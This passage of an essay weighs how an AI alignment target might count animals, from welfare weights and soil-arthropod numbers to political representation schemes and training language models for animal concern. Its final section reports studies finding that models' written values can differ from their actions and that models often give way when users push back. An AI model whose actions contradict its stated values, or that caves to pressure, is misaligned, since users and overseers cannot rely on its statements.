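In the largest of these groups, humans have either less than 1% of the influence or a comfortable majority, depending on which published method the AI's builders choose. The majority also depends on how many fish there are. With 1,000 trillion fish, humans would have only about 6% of the influence by neuron count.

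The welfare weights are also extremely uncertain. According to Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, the figure for pigs is the middle of a 90% range from 0.005 to 1.031. The range for shrimps is 0 to 1.149, so a shrimp might conceivably matter more than a person. The same post reports a colleague's estimate that a human's capacity for welfare is between 1 and about 100,000 times a chicken's. On that estimate, the world's chickens would count the same as somewhere between 240,000 and 24 billion people.

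All these numbers are small compared with the number of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate that the world's soil contains about 10 million trillion (10¹⁹) of them, or more than a billion for every person. The true figure is probably within a factor of two of this. About 95% are mites and springtails. If each arthropod and each person had an equal share, all of humanity would have about as much influence as six people have in a base of 8 billion.

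Giving soil arthropods less weight than people would do little to stop them from outweighing humanity. If weight depended on neuron count, the roughly 10¹⁹ soil arthropods would need an average of only 69 neurons each to match humanity as a group, and even the smallest known insects have thousands. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has suggested multiplying a being's weight by the probability that it is sentient. If there were a 1% chance that soil arthropods are sentient, and each would then matter a millionth as much as a person, together they would still count for as much as 100 billion people (10¹⁹ × 0.01 × 0.000001), more than twelve times the number now alive.

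Even if mites have no volition about most questions, they might still have an interest in land that people want to use. An AI that added up interests would have to decide whether draining a marsh was good or bad for the trillions of mites in it, which depends on whether their lives are worth living. Tomasik notes that pessimists about wild animals' welfare might prefer there to be fewer of them. In his example, a female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and if the population is stable, nearly all of the young die before they can breed. So the AI might have a strong reason to protect the marsh or an equally strong reason to drain it, and human wishes might barely affect the decision.

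People could also change these numbers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, projects that the number of farmed animals alive at any time could double between 2023 and 2033, with invertebrates making up three quarters of them by then. If animals got shares in the base, insect farmers would add new members every week. Anyone who wanted people to keep more influence would have a motive to kill animals before the AI counted them.

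A cap on the animals' combined share would prevent this kind of swamping, as it would for future generations. A right for animals to block decisions that harm them would need limits, since almost any building site harms some mites. A rule forbidding an AI to cause severe suffering that it could easily avoid seems more workable, and it doesn't depend on how many animals there are.

### Representation without votes

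Political theorists who want democracies to represent animals have mostly avoided the problem of numbers, because they don't propose giving animals votes. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka divide animals by their relations with us. They argue that domesticated animals should be our fellow citizens, because humans bred them to live in and depend on human society. Wild animals should have something like sovereignty over their own territory. Pigeons, rats and other animals that live among us without belonging to anyone should be "denizens", with a right to stay but not full citizenship.

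People who knew a citizen dog well would notice what it liked and help to make that count, much as a supporter might for a person with a profound cognitive disability. The dog would not choose between parties. This comes closer to following the dog's wishes than to applying a general theory of what is good for dogs. The scheme also gives 10 trillion fish a sea instead of a share of the votes, which keeps them out of human politics. That separation would be harder to arrange with a superintelligence, because its decisions could affect every part of the ocean unless it deliberately left some places alone.

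Alasdair Cochrane objects to making animals' rights depend on the group they belong to. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018) he argues that the interests of all sentient animals deserve equal consideration, and that legislatures should include dedicated representatives for them. A legislature could set the number of these representatives without counting animals, so breeding more hens wouldn't give anyone more power. But animals, like people not yet born, can't dismiss a representative who ignores their interests.

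Robert Garner distinguishes between a democracy protecting animals because enough voters want it to and protecting them because they have a right to have their interests considered, whatever voters want. Like Moret, he defends the second view with the all-affected principle. Human proxies would have to represent the animals. Garner's distinction is close to the one between indirect and direct inclusion, except that he includes animals' interests rather than what they would want after idealisation.

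All of these theories rely on people to work out what animals need, and they separate whether an animal counts from how many votes it gets. SCEV treats them as one question. An AI could separate them by giving advocates for animals a fixed role in its decisions, or by treating some of the animals' interests as limits on what it may do.

Countries' modest attempts to represent animals have depended on voters' goodwill. From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer who acted for animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 the lawyer in that post, Antoine Goetschel, lost a cruelty case against an angler who had taken about ten minutes to land a pike. That year about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to require such a lawyer in every canton, and Zurich soon abolished its own post. In the United Kingdom, a 2022 law created an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have properly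 considered a policy's effects on animals. Ministers must respond to its reports but don't have to change the policy.

### Animals in the training of AI models

Recent proposals for AI are considerably less demanding than SCEV. In *AI Alignment* (2025), Moret and three colleagues, including Singer, argue that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. They say we should prevent harm to animals when doing so doesn't involve significant costs. In a 2026 reply to critics, summarised on PhilPeople, they explain that they chose a "basic" level for practical reasons, not because they think animals are owed no more. They agree that different uses of AI may call for different levels of concern.

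Under this proposal, developers would build in concern for animals from the start, so animals wouldn't have to wait for people's extrapolated volitions to favour them. It also doesn't require idealising animals or counting mites. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that developers who define harm as harm to humans have already made a moral choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that AI may eventually need an ethical framework for sharing the world fairly with animals and digital minds.

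Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce such concern. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, further on artificial documents that expressed concern for animals. They trained a comparison model on documents about urban density instead. After instruction training, the first model scored 55.7% on a test of responses to questions involving harm to animals, and the second scored 44.8%. The first model's responses also showed more compassion towards humans, and the researchers found no significant change in its safety or general ability.

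Those scores describe what a model writes, which may differ from what it does. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to judge 1,003 statements that put animals' interests below ours because of their species. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), leading models in that test recognised the prejudice but rarely condemned it. It adds that earlier tests gave models no tools, so they couldn't show whether a model that wrote kindly about bulls would still buy bullfight tickets.

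Anima International reports a similar gap. Most current models call animal welfare important when asked directly, but they differ widely in whether they will defend it when it conflicts with something else or the user pushes back. The post suggests training them on practical cases that most people could accept, such as a purchasing agent that chooses higher-welfare eggs at a reasonable extra cost. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this training would produce acceptable answers to much harder questions, such as whether to alter wild species so that they no longer hunt each other.
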